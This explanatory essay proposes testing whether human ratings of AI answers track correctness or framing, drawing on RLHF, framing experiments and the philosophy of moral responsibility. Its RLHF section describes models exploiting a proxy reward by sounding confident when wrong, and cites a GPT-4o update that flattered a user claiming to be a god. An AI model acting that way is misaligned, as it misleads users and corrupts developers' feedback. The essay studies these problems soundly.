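# Testing whether human approval of AI outputs responds to reasons or to framing

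## What is the test, and what problem does it answer?

Companies train and evaluate AI systems partly on human approval, which is a person's favourable judgment of an output, given as a rating, a yes or no, or a choice between two outputs. The people who give these judgments, called raters, respond to what an answer says, but also to its length, its tone and how sure it sounds. A chatbot rewarded for approval can therefore gain by giving better answers or by presenting the same answers more appealingly, and approval figures alone do not show which it did.

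One proposed way to tell whether approval responds to reasons or to framing is to change the output and see whether the approval changes. Under this proposal, approval is genuine if it would change when something that matters about the output changes, but not when only something that doesn't matter changes.

### How approval becomes a training signal

Human approval shapes a finished system mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes three steps. First, developers train a language model, which has already learned to predict the next word of a text, to follow instructions. Second, they collect raters' judgments of its answers and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts approval. Third, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores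 them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built the version that set the pattern, InstructGPT, at OpenAI and described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers and then ranked the model's answers. They trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The reward model then replaced the contractors in the last stage, which used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size.

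In that project, Ouyang and colleagues used contractors' ratings both to train the model and as their main way of evaluating it. Other checks suggested that the gain was not all presentation. Contractors who had produced no training data liked the new model about as much as those who had, and on tasks where an answer should stick to a supplied text, the model made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). But if the people who evaluate a model and the people whose ratings trained it are both swayed by confident prose, the evaluation will count more confident prose as an improvement even when the answers are no better.

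Most approval data consists of comparisons. In the usual interface, as Lambert describes it, a person sees two answers and rates which is better, often on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Developers commonly reduce the rating to a choice of A or B before training on it. The chosen answer was only judged better than the other one, so both may be wrong.

To get from choices to scores, developers use a statistical model from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every answer a score r and assumes that

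P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

where exp is the exponential function. In words: each answer has a strength, exp(r), and the chance that a rater picks A is A's share of the two strengths together. Only the gap between the scores counts. With equal scores the chance is 50%, with A one point ahead it is about 73%, with A two points ahead about 88%, and adding ten points to every answer would change nothing. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the choices that raters made come out as probable as possible. For each pair, training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's actual choice.

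The formula has no term for why a rater preferred an output, and the reward model has to reduce whatever moved the raters to one number. *Lecture 8*, from the teaching material for Lambert's book, makes the same point and adds that preferences themselves depend on context and framing.

Developers no longer rely on RLHF alone for this training. They now reward correctness directly for mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. Approval still matters a good deal in safety training, personalisation and evaluation, according to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In these areas, there is often no answer key for checking a rater's judgement.

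### Framing effects, and why they are a problem in a learned signal

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same options are described differently. The classic medical example is *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (McNeil and colleagues, 1982), which asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read the results as chances of living, others as chances of dying. Of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 survive the operation, or 10 die during it. Nobody dies during radiation treatment, but only 22 of 100 patients are alive after five years, compared with 34 after surgery. Surgery was markedly more attractive in the survival wording, to physicians as well as to patients and students. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reports that 75%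 chose surgery when given survival figures and 58% when given mortality figures.

Macchi and Zulato repeated the experiment with 150 students and found a much larger gap, 81% against 20%. They also suspected that the two descriptions were less equivalent than they looked. The original text gives deaths as running totals: 10 during surgery, 32 by one year, 66 by five years. Some readers added these up and got 108 deaths among 100 patients. In a second study, Macchi and Zulato gave the new deaths in each period (10, then 22 more, then 34 more), and the effect vanished, with 73% choosing surgery in one wording and 71% in the other.

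That result does not rule out framing effects in general. In a related and much-studied kind, people choose between a sure outcome and a gamble, and the wording presents the outcomes as gains or as losses. FORRT's *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, an entry in a register of replications, lists a 2026 experiment with 1,697 participants in which these effects persisted even when the options were matched and completely described. Macchi and Zulato's result is still a caution for anyone who runs this sort of test, because two arithmetically equal versions may give readers different information. A shift in approval is then partly a response to a fact, even if readers misread it.

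A framing effect could also arise in the training of a chatbot. Suppose a user asks for the largest amount of a certain painkiller that an adult may take in a day, and the correct figure is 4 grams. The answer may give 4 grams or a dangerously wrong 8. It may state the figure flatly or hedge it with phrases like "it is probably around" and "I could be mistaken". The limit is well established, so the hedges add no information about the medicine.

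Some invented numbers show how the Bradley-Terry formula handles this. Suppose that when two answers give the same dose, raters pick the confident one three times in four. The fitted gap is then the logarithm of 3, about 1.1 points. When two answers sound alike but differ in the dose, suppose raters pick the correct one only three times in five, since few of them look it up. That gap is the logarithm of 1.5, about 0.4 points. If the two effects add, the confident wrong answer outscores the hedged right one by 0.7 points, and the reward model predicts that raters would choose it two times out of three. An answer that is both right and confident still scores highest, so the scores favor giving the correct dose when the chatbot knows it. When it doesn't, the scores still favor sounding confident, which adds nearly three times as many points as being right.

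Collecting more data would not remove a framing effect. Random error, the variation in a rater's judgments of the same output under the same conditions, tends to cancel out as judgments accumulate. But a framing effect pushes most raters in the same direction, so a larger dataset would only give a more precise estimate of the 1.1 points.

Training then reinforces whatever the score rewards. Lambert treats this as unavoidable in RLHF, because the score is only a proxy for what developers want, and a model trained hard enough on a proxy will exploit the difference. Lambert cites an experiment that split a set of preference data in half and fitted a reward model to each half. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the reward model used for training no longer carried over to the other. This comparison is a good check for quirks of a particular reward model but a poor one for framing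 effects, because both halves come from the same raters and reflect the same taste for confidence.

There are signs that this happens in practice. Lambert lists several biases that pass easily from preference data into finished models, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting, and agreement with the user's stated beliefs. Preference data can also put too much weight on being supportive or confident and too little on being accurate or suitably uncertain. Lambert's example is the April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model warmly encouraged a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet.

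### The two halves of the test

A reason-relevant feature of an output is one that ought to affect whether people approve it. A framing feature is one that can affect approval but ought not to. The relevance standard is the rule or authority that sorts features into these two groups. In the painkiller example, the standard can be the official dosing information. The number of grams is then reason-relevant, and the confidence of the prose is framing because the dose limit is so well settled.

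The test uses altered versions of an output, which are copies with one chosen feature changed and everything else left the same. For example, one altered version of the confident answer that gives 4 grams changes the 4 to an 8. Approval should fall. This half of the test is called sensitivity, and it requires a change in the right direction, so a rater who preferred the 8-gram answer would fail. Another altered version keeps the dose at 4 grams but adds the hedges. Approval should stay the same, and this half of the test is called invariance.

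We can rarely settle either question with ordinary preference data, because two answers sampled from a model tend to differ in many ways at once. Suppose a rater sees a confident answer with the right dose of a painkiller beside a hedged answer with the wrong dose, and picks the first. The rater may know the right dose, or may know nothing about painkillers and like the firm tone. The dataset records the same choice in both cases. To tell these two raters apart, we need a pair of answers that differ only in dose or only in tone.

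The test must check both that approval resists changes in framing and that it responds to reasons. A rater who approves everything would pass the first check, because adding a hedge, bullet point or compliment never changes their verdict. They would fail the second, because they would still approve a medical answer after its recommended dose was doubled.

The opposite extreme is a rater who reacts to everything. This rater has perfect sensitivity, marking the answer down when the dose goes from 4 grams to 8, but also marks it down when hedges are added or bullet points are removed. This rater is harder to dismiss than the first because the judgments do contain the information that matters. However, a reward model fitted to them will also learn the rater's preference for firm prose. A test of sensitivity alone, which is roughly a test of whether raters can tell right answers from wrong ones,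 would miss this problem.

To pass the test, a rater must give the two 4-gram answers the same mark and the two 8-gram answers a lower one. A rater who goes by confidence alone fails both requirements.

Whether a stylistic feature counts as framing depends on the question and on the standard used to judge the answer. Lambert contrasts two replies to a person who is panicking about a presentation the next day, one brusque and one warm, with overlapping advice. The warmth is arguably part of what that person needs, so a rater who prefers the warm reply may be responding to a good reason. Hedging can also be part of a good answer. If the safe dose depended on the user's weight and the user had not given it, an answer that sounded unsure would be more accurate. A pass or fail on the test is therefore no better than the standard used to separate reasons from framing.

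### A proposal assembled from tested parts

No publication appears to apply both halves of the test to approval of AI outputs under one name, so the test is best taken as a proposal whose parts come from different fields. The idea that a response is genuine if different reasons would have changed it comes mainly from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who used it to explain moral responsibility. Framing experiments like the lung cancer study have measured the other half, invariance, for decades.

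The closest work in machine learning is by Ghafouri and colleagues. They argue that the field has refined its methods for combining raters' judgments but has hardly asked whether those judgments express preferences, and they warn that reward models may learn framing effects instead of values. They treat stability across equivalent wordings as one mark of a genuine preference. Part of their evidence uses both halves of the test. They took pairs of similar prompts that the same people had rated for harmfulness and sorted the pairs by content. Two prompts that meant the same thing in different words should have received close ratings, and a prompt that was plainly worse than its pair should have been rated more harmful.

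Their study differs from the proposal in two important ways. Its raters judged how harmful requests were, not whether to approve answers. Ghafouri and colleagues drew their prompt pairs from an existing dataset by measuring similarity of meaning, so the prompts in a pair could differ in several respects at once. They also ran a small supplementary survey that came closer to the proposal, in which participants rated prompts with only minimal changes of wording. About 13% of participants scored equivalent versions inconsistently. However, the survey was not a controlled experiment, and changes of surface wording test only invariance.

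## What does reasons-responsiveness mean in the philosophy of responsibility?

The sensitivity half of the test comes from a debate about when people are morally responsible for what they do. Fischer and Ravizza gave the best-known answer based on reasons-responsiveness in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, the third chapter of their book *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity of whatever produces an action to recognise reasons and to produce a different action when the reasons differ.

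Fischer had published an early version in 1987 as *Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, which later appeared in Polish as *Zdolność reagowania na racje a odpowiedzialność moralna* (2021). The essay starts from cases most people agree on. A hypnotist gives a man an urge to hit whoever is nearby when the telephone rings. The phone rings, and he punches a friend. He would have done so however strong his reasons against it, so blaming him makes little sense. Someone who gives five percent of their salary to a charity after thinking it over deserves credit, and we assume they would have kept the money if they had discovered serious financial abuse at the charity.

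Fischer rejected one obvious explanation, that the donor was free to do otherwise and the hypnotised man was not. His reason was a kind of thought experiment that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969.

### Guidance control and the mechanism behind an action

In a typical Frankfurt case, Jones is deciding whether to cheat on an exam. Black, a neuroscientist, wants him to cheat and has secretly put a chip in his brain. If Jones shows any inclination to stay honest, Black will use the chip to make him decide to cheat. But Jones decides to cheat for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Many philosophers conclude that Jones is responsible for cheating even though he could not have done anything else.

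Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, describes the lesson as a distinction between two kinds of control. A person has regulative control if they have real access to alternatives, and guidance control if they steer their own behaviour in what actually happens, whether or not any alternative was open. Jones has only guidance control, and Fischer holds that this is enough for responsibility, though he admits his argument for this is not decisive.

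An agent has guidance control of an action when it comes from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. The mechanism is the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation or, in the case that Black was preparing for, electrical interference with the brain. (What makes a mechanism the agent's own is a separate requirement, and it bears on whether approval that passes the test is genuine.)

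We can test whether Jones's mechanism responds to reasons by imagining cases in which he has different reasons but the same kind of mechanism operates. Suppose Jones had known about a camera in the exam room. If his ordinary deliberation would then have led him to decide against cheating, that is evidence that the mechanism responds to reasons. Black's readiness to step in doesn't affect this test, because the chip would have replaced Jones's deliberation with a different mechanism.

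These imagined cases help describe the process that actually ran. A smoke alarm is in working order because it would sound if there were smoke, even when there is none. Similarly, Fischer says that other possible situations matter only because they help specify the dispositions at work in the actual one.

### Recognising a reason and acting on it

In the 1987 essay, Fischer compared a strong and a weak version of the responsiveness that responsibility might require. Under the strong version, if there had been sufficient reason to do otherwise and the same mechanism had operated, the agent would have recognised the reason, chosen accordingly and carried out the choice. Of the situations in which such a reason exists, the relevant one is the one most like the actual world.

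Strong responsiveness is too demanding a condition for responsibility. Fischer imagines going to a basketball game when he has no reason not to. If there had been a reason to stay home, it would have been a manuscript deadline, and he would have gone anyway out of weakness of will. He is surely still responsible for going. Strong responsiveness would also excuse almost everyone who knowingly does wrong. A shoplifter who knows that the theft is wrong has a sufficient reason not to steal but steals anyway.

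Weak responsiveness requires only some possible situation, however remote, in which the same mechanism operates and the agent does otherwise when there is sufficient reason to. Fischer would have stayed at home if the ticket had cost $1,000, so he meets this condition. But the condition is too easy to satisfy, and Fischer and Ravizza replaced it with an intermediate one, moderate reasons-responsiveness. They distinguished receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, from reactivity, the ability to choose in accordance with them, and set a higher standard for receptivity.

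*A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) sets out the conditions for reasons-responsiveness. A mechanism is regularly receptive if there is an understandable pattern of possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise. Some of these reasons must be moral. A mechanism is weakly reactive if, in at least one such situation, the agent also does otherwise for that reason.

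A concert ticket illustrates why the pattern of reasons a person recognises matters. Suppose you buy the ticket for $50 and would have recognised $5 million as too much, but not $6 million. You are receptive to at least one reason. But unless you can explain the difference, your recognition that $5 million is too much looks like an accident, and it is doubtful that you grasp what a price is. Fischer and Ravizza judge the pattern from the viewpoint of a third person who understands the agent's values and beliefs, so a billionaire and a student can have different price limits.

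They require no such pattern in reactivity because they think reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise can react to any of them. This part of the theory has drawn some of the heaviest criticism.

### Is one reaction enough?

Alfred Mele offers the counterexample of Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years. Fred misses his daughter's wedding, but he would have gone out and attended if his house had been on fire that day, because he fears fires even more than leaving the house. There is therefore a possible situation in which he reacts to a sufficient reason, so under the theory he is responsible for staying at home. Mele finds this hard to believe, since only a raging fire could have made Fred leave.

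In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) accept that Fred is responsible but deny that he is therefore to blame. Being responsible, in their sense, means being a suitable candidate for praise or blame, and a person can be responsible for a morally neutral act. They also want to preserve the difference between Fred, whose fear is strong, and someone with an irresistible urge. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that a single reaction in extreme circumstances makes Fred responsible. By 2006, Fischer was willing to accept a stronger condition, under which reactions in remote situations might not count.

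Michael McKenna suggested repairing the account by requiring the agent to react in more than one situation, though still in a less extensive pattern than for receptivity. Waller (2014), in *Revising Reasons Reactivity*, addresses Mele's case by distinguishing weakly from strongly sufficient reasons.

*Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) makes a more thorough change by treating responsiveness as a matter of degree. It compares two friends who promise to collect you from the airport and don't come. Marcia is depressed and could hardly get off the couch. Thomas was watching a favourite film. Either of them would have got up for a million dollars or to escape a fire, so both meet the minimum. But a duller film would have been enough to get Thomas to the airport, while Marcia would have stayed home even if her circumstances had been very different.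 Coates and Swenson measure reactivity by how much the world would have to differ before the agent acted on a sufficient reason. By that measure, Thomas is more reactive and more to blame.

They also grade receptivity by the range of reasons a person notices and by how much sense the pattern makes. If a man with little money thinks $1,000 is too much for a Super Bowl ticket but $500 is not, he is less receptive than one who thinks both prices are too high. His pattern still makes more sense than that of someone who thinks $1,000 is too much but $1,001 is not.

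Treating reasons-responsiveness as a matter of degree fits the examples better than setting a single threshold. The drawback is that there is no formula for how similar two possible worlds are, and Coates and Swenson concede that such judgments are holistic. One can avoid possible worlds by asking whether a mechanism responds to reasons often enough over a span of time in this world. Fred's ten years indoors would then count heavily against his being responsible, which matches Mele's verdict. However, a track record includes no responses to kinds of reasons the person has never faced.

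Todd and Tognazzini raise a separate problem for receptivity. They imagine Tony, who recognises that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them but is unable to see your pain that way. He slaps you to amuse a friend. His mechanism lets him recognise and react to many reasons, so he seems to meet the conditions, yet he could not have recognised the one reason that applied. If Fischer and Ravizza reply that his pattern of recognising reasons is too odd to meet the conditions, then he is not responsible for slapping anyone else either, even when he fully sees why he shouldn't. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that the theory must also require the agent to be able to recognise the reason that is actually present, which a general ability to recognise reasons does not guarantee.

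### Frank and Insensitive Frank

All these versions except the track record explain responsibility by what would have happened in other circumstances. Carolina Sartorio argues that this conflicts with the lesson of the Frankfurt cases. If Black's chip is irrelevant because it did nothing, she reasons, other things that never happened seem irrelevant too.

In Sartorio's example, Frank shoots his enemy Furt out of revenge, but would have held back if he had learned that Furt had five children to support. Insensitive Frank shoots an enemy for similar reasons, but neither learning of five children nor a whole range of other reasons would have stopped him. On a reasons-responsiveness theory, Frank acts freely and Insensitive Frank does not. Yet the two shootings seem to have the same causes. Sartorio holds that two actions can differ in freedom only if the relevant parts of their causal histories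 differ, and the theory does not appear to supply such a difference.

She solves this by counting absences as causes. The absence of such children was part of what caused Frank to shoot, but it had no influence on Insensitive Frank. On her account, an agent is sensitive to reasons if the action is caused by the absence of sufficient reasons against it, for a wide enough range of reasons. This also avoids the awkward question of when two mechanisms are of the same kind.

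The account depends on contested claims about causation. Franklin (2016), reviewing Sartorio's book *Causation and Free Will*, points to a gap in the argument. Sartorio argues that because Frank would have acted differently if the missing reason had been present, its absence was a cause of what he did. But in other work she denies that such dependence is enough for causation. Counting absences as causes also produces a great many causes. If a lack of good films causes me to stay at home this weekend, then so does a lack of violent intruders to drive me out.

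*Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* (2022) offers a way to keep the original theory by treating the problem as one about explanation. When a fragile glass falls and does not break, its fragility seems to explain nothing, and Frank's capacity to hold back likewise seems to explain nothing when he shoots. But this impression assumes that only causes explain. The philosopher David Lewis had a broader view, on which explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history.

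Frank's responsiveness does reveal something about the mental states that led him to shoot. He shoots partly because he believes that Furt should be killed, and he would have given up that belief on hearing about the children. Insensitive Frank has a belief with the same content, but no evidence could make him give it up. If a mental state is defined partly by how it interacts with other states, then different kinds of belief caused the two shootings. Black's chip remains irrelevant because we learn nothing from its presence about the states that led Jones to cheat.

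I find the reply convincing up to a point.

It works well when unresponsiveness comes from something like a delusion, the article's own comparison. It is less clear that it works for a killer who is merely callous. He may form beliefs normally, and few people would excuse him just because five children would not have changed his mind.

### What carries over to approval

A rater's approval is also an action that reasons may or may not have produced, so much of this account applies to it too. Suppose two raters approve the painkiller answer that wrongly gives 8 grams instead of 4. One doesn't notice that the figure is wrong, which is a failure of receptivity. The other notices but approves anyway, perhaps because the answer is friendly and thorough. This is a failure of reactivity. The first rater needs medical knowledge or time to look up the dose, while the second needs different instructions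 or incentives. Because their ratings are identical, someone has to ask them what errors they saw to tell the two failures apart.

As in the ticket example, a rater who rejects 8 grams but accepts 12 has probably not understood the dose limit, and testing only one altered version would never reveal this. A rater who would object only to 400 grams is weakly reactive, like Fred, and of little use. Finding the smallest error that lowers approval is more informative. Coates and Swenson's graded view suggests roughly this approach, and grams are easier to compare than possible worlds. A rater may also resemble Tony and catch wrong doses for every medicine except the painkiller, so success with other medicines is limited evidence about this one.

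The standard for rater approval should be higher than the one for moral responsibility, though. Fischer and Ravizza were looking for the least responsiveness that makes a person responsible for an action. A rater who approves answers out of laziness is fully responsible for doing so, but the ratings are still worthless as training data. Developers need approval that closely follows the quality of the answers, which is nearer to the strong responsiveness that Fischer thought too demanding for responsibility.

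Holding the mechanism fixed means testing the same kind of judgment that the rater originally made. Suppose a rater approved the original answer after skimming it for twenty seconds. If an experimenter then shows the 4-gram and 8-gram versions side by side, the rater notices the difference and checks the dose. The experiment has then tested careful checking, even though the original approval came from skimming. It is harder to decide how narrowly to define the kind of judgment. "Reading under time pressure" may be too broad if the rater was also at the end of a long shift, but if the definition includes every detail of the occasion, the judgment can't be repeated.

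Frankfurt cases show why a test should observe the rater's own judgment rather than the recorded approval. Suppose rating software records an approval whatever the rater clicks. A rater who knows the correct dose can still approve the 4-gram answer for good reasons. If the dose were changed to 8 grams, the rater's judgment would change but the recorded approval would not.

Sartorio's challenge applies here too. Suppose two raters approve the 4-gram answer, one because she knows the limit and the other because he likes the firm tone. Why should it matter what they would have said about an 8-gram answer that neither saw? The 2022 reply suggests that her knowledge of the limit already influenced her approval, and that how she would react to the 8-gram answer is evidence of this. The question also matters in practice, because a chatbot in training produces many answers, some with wrong doses,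 and the reward model has to score those too. What the raters would say about a wrong dose then affects actual scores.

### Where the invariance half comes from

A person can be moderately reasons-responsive and still react to things that are not reasons. A rater who reacts to everything, including wrong doses and needless hedges, would qualify. Requiring an understandable pattern of responses helps a little. It would rule out a rater who overlooks wrong doses only when the prose is confident, but not one who always notices wrong doses and also gives extra credit for tone.

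Philosophers of responsibility come closest to this issue when they discuss social psychology. Some classic experiments suggest that situations influence people more than they realise, and that people respond to reasons less than they think. A common defence appeals to patterns of behaviour across possible worlds, and Sartorio, in *Situations and Responsiveness to Reasons*, finds a problem with it. Another view, close to the invariance half of the test, is that people do not act freely when they are influenced by features they would reject as reasons. Stammers (2016), in *Situation, Reason and the Extended Agent*, disagrees, arguing that this view conflates three different grounds for rejecting a reason and considers too short a stretch of behaviour. The debate is about whether such influences undermine freedom, so resolving it would not settle whether they spoil a rating.

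The invariance requirement comes from the study of choice. In 1986 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman wrote that rational choice requires different descriptions of the same choice problem to lead to the same preference.

Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) might seem to provide both halves at once. *Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* draws an analogy between Fischer's theory and Nozick's account of knowledge, under which a person knows something if it is true, the person believes it, and two further conditions hold:

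- If it were false, the person would not believe it.
- If it were true, the person would believe it.

Nozick meant the second condition to cover nearby situations in which the claim stays true while other things change. The person should still believe the claim in those situations, so the condition is not empty even though the claim is already true. Nozick also held the method of forming the belief fixed, much as Fischer and Ravizza hold the mechanism fixed. In his example, a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill, the family would have told her he was fine, and she would have believed them. She still knows he is well, because she would have noticed an illness by looking at him.

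If the claim is that an answer deserves approval, the first condition is a form of sensitivity: the rater would not approve the answer if the dose were wrong. The second condition covers much of invariance, because the 4-gram answer still deserves approval after someone adds empty hedges, so the rater should still approve it.

But the conditions concern nearby situations, so a rater can meet both without checking the doses. If a chatbot sounds confident only when it is right, its wrong answers will be full of hedges, and a rater who goes by tone alone will reject them. The same rater would approve an altered answer that keeps the confident tone but changes 4 grams to 8. This chatbot would not have written that answer, but it may start to write such answers once training has rewarded its confidence.

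Nozick's conditions also apply to beliefs, which a person either has or lacks, while most approval data consists of comparisons. A rater may believe that both the confident and the hedged 4-gram answers deserve approval, and reject both 8-gram answers, yet still prefer the confident 4-gram answer to the hedged one. These beliefs can all satisfy Nozick's conditions, and the reward model will still learn to favour confidence. Tversky and Kahneman's condition rules out this preference, provided the two answers describe the same advice.

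## How is the test stated and scored?

Both halves of the test are claims about how a rater would respond if an output were different. Statisticians write such claims in potential outcomes notation, which shows what a tester has to measure and what no experiment can observe directly.

### Approval as a potential outcome

A potential outcome is the result that would follow if a particular person received a particular treatment. In a drug trial, each patient's potential outcomes are their health with the drug and their health without it. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) applies the idea to preference data. The treatment is the prompt and pair of answers that a rater sees, and the outcome is the rater's choice. Each rater also has potential choices for all the pairs they never saw.

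For the test, let

Y_i(m, f)

be the approval that rater i would give to an output with reason-relevant features m and framing features f. Y can be a mark, or simply 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. The prompt and the rater's way of judging stay the same throughout, much as Fischer and Ravizza hold the mechanism fixed. If m is better than m′ by the relevance standard, the two halves of the test are:

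- Sensitivity: Y_i(m, f) − Y_i(m′, f) > 0
- Invariance: Y_i(m, f) − Y_i(m, f′) = 0

Each difference is a causal effect because it compares the same rater's potential outcomes under two conditions that differ only in the feature the tester changed. In the painkiller example, m is the correct 4 grams, m′ is 8 grams, and f and f′ are the confident and hedged tones. With yes-or-no approval, a rater's four potential outcomes can form 16 patterns. The only pattern that passes is approving both 4-gram answers and rejecting both 8-gram answers.

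### A worked example

Suppose four large groups of raters each see one version of the painkiller answer and say whether they approve it. Under the relevance standard, tone counts as framing here. The approval rates in this table are invented.

| | Confident | Hedged | Gain from confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 grams (right) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 8 grams (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Loss from the error | 0.30 | 0.50 | |

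The average effect of correctness is 0.40, the mean of 0.30 and 0.50, and the average effect of tone is 0.30. These raters do respond to the dose, but tone, which should have no effect, has an effect three quarters as large.

Confidence cuts the raters' reaction to the error from 0.50 to 0.30. Statisticians call this difference of 0.20 an interaction. It also appears in the last column, where confidence adds twice as much approval to the wrong answer as to the right one. A tester who reported only the two averages would miss that confident prose does the most harm when the answer is dangerous.

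The averages also depend on how much weight each condition gets. Zhao and Ding (2021), in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments*, show that common ways of analysing such a table use different weights, so they estimate different effects from the same data. They suggest that weights matching the intended use can be more informative than equal ones. If the chatbot sounds confident in 90% of its answers, the average effect of correctness is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.50, or 0.32. If training then makes the chatbot confident all the time, the average effect falls to 0.30. The weights would make no difference if there were no interaction.

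Part of the interaction comes from using percentages. When the dose is wrong, the odds of approval for the confident answer fall sixfold, from 9:1 to 1.5:1. For the hedged answer they fall about ninefold, from 7:3 to 1:4. Confidence still weakens the reaction to the error on the odds scale, but by less.

### Choices in scoring

A tester has to decide whether to measure approval by a threshold or by degree. Suppose a rater gives the confident 4-gram answer 9 out of 10 and the hedged one 7, and approves anything above 5. The rater approves both answers, so yes-or-no approval is invariant even though the scores differ. That difference is harmless if a company only uses approval to decide whether an answer is good enough to release, but it matters if the rater has to choose between the two.

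Tests of reward models raise the same issue. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite one answer in a pair to change a single attribute, such as its correctness or assertiveness, and checked whether the reward model's preference flipped. In their illustration, a student asks how to pass a chemistry exam. The preferred answer scored lower when it was made vaguer, but it fell behind the other answer only when it was rewritten to recommend copying from a friend.

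Whether a preference flips therefore depends partly on the rival answer. The vaguer advice might have lost to a stronger one. *DynaCF* (2026) records both how much the gap between two answers changes and whether the preference reverses.

Only a change in the right direction counts as sensitivity, but a shift in either direction breaks invariance, so averaging over raters can hide failures of invariance. If half the raters add a point for confidence and half subtract one, the average effect is zero even though every rater fails. Averaging the absolute sizes of the shifts would reveal these failures, but it would also count random error as a framing effect, because chance differences would no longer cancel out.

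Even when everyone shifts in the same direction, we can infer little about individual raters from group figures. In the table, 60% of raters approve the confident wrong answer, so at most 40% can pass the test. The share who pass could also be zero, because the four kinds of failure (rejecting either right answer or approving either wrong one) occur at rates of 10%, 30%, 60% and 20%, which add up to 120%, enough for every rater to fail at least once. A developer who pools all the ratings to fit a reward model may care mainly about the group effect, but one who is deciding which raters to keep needs to know about individuals.

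A single judgment may also differ from a rater's general habit. Jiang and colleagues repeated their rewrites over many comparisons and calculated how often each of 15 attributes flipped a model's preference. One of their three reward models had trained on a dataset about harmlessness, and on that dataset it was especially sensitive to changes that made the preferred answer more harmful, so the method can detect habits. But a rater with a good overall record may still, like Tony, miss the one reason that applies in a particular case.

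### Showing both versions to one rater or to different raters

An individual's response can be measured by showing the same rater both versions, assuming that reading the first doesn't affect the judgment of the second. *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin, 2012) defines a unit as a physical object at a particular time, and only one of a unit's potential outcomes can ever be observed. By this definition, a rater who has already read one version is a different unit, so the two judgments are not strictly two potential outcomes for one unit.

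Showing the same rater both versions of an answer will probably bias the result. Seeing two different doses side by side can prompt a rater who normally skims to check them, so the test may overstate sensitivity to reasons. It may also overstate invariance to framing, since a rater who sees the same dose in two tones may guess the purpose of the test and give both the same mark to look consistent. Placing the versions far apart among other answers should help, though some raters will remember the earlier one.

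A tester can avoid this problem by showing each version to different raters, chosen at random. Random assignment is essential because raters who would otherwise see different answers may also have different tastes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and tend to like such detailed answers. Comparing raters who happened to see jargon with those who didn't would mix up the effect of the jargon with the experts' tastes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard random allocation of prompts and answers across a representative population as the gold standard.

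This design needs its own assumptions, and Dasgupta and colleagues list two. A person's outcome must not depend on which treatments other people receive, and there must be no hidden versions of a treatment. Raters who discuss the answers with each other would violate the first assumption. The second would fail if some "hedged" answers read "it is probably around 4 grams" and others "I could be mistaken", since the two phrases may affect approval differently.

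The main drawback is that the design gives only group averages, so any value from 0 to 40% remains possible in the example. A tester with enough raters could use both designs. If the error lowers approval by 0.30 when separate groups see the confident answers, but by 0.80 when the same raters see them side by side, much of the sensitivity in the side-by-side test probably comes from the more careful reading it encourages.

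### Precedents in language technology

Software engineers have long tested programs whose correct output nobody knows. One solution, metamorphic testing, is to check how the output changes when the input changes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought this approach to language models with a method called CheckList. Its invariance tests make changes to the input that should not affect the output, and its directional tests make changes that should shift the output in a particular direction.

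Ribeiro and colleagues applied CheckList to commercial systems that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Replacing one place name with another in a tweet to an airline should not change the score, but Google's system failed this test 20.8% of the time. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" should not make the tweet more positive. They counted a failure only when the score rose by more than 0.1, and Google's system still failed 34.6% of the time.

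This directional test is weaker than the sensitivity half of the proposal. A system that ignored the insult would pass, because its score would not go up. Other CheckList tests do require the output to change. For example, if two questions both ask for the population of England and the tester changes England to Turkey in one, the system should stop classifying them as duplicates.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) introduced contrast sets, which focus on sensitivity. Experts take an item from an existing test and edit it slightly so that the right answer changes. A model gets credit for consistency only if it answers the original and every edited version correctly. One model classified 93.8% of the original film reviews correctly and 84.2% of the edited ones, and got both versions right for 77.8% of the pairs. People scored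 94.3% on the original reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so the edits had not simply made the reviews harder. On a task that asks whether a sentence is true of two photographs, model accuracy fell from 76.4% to 61.1%, and the model got every version right in only 30.1% of the sets.

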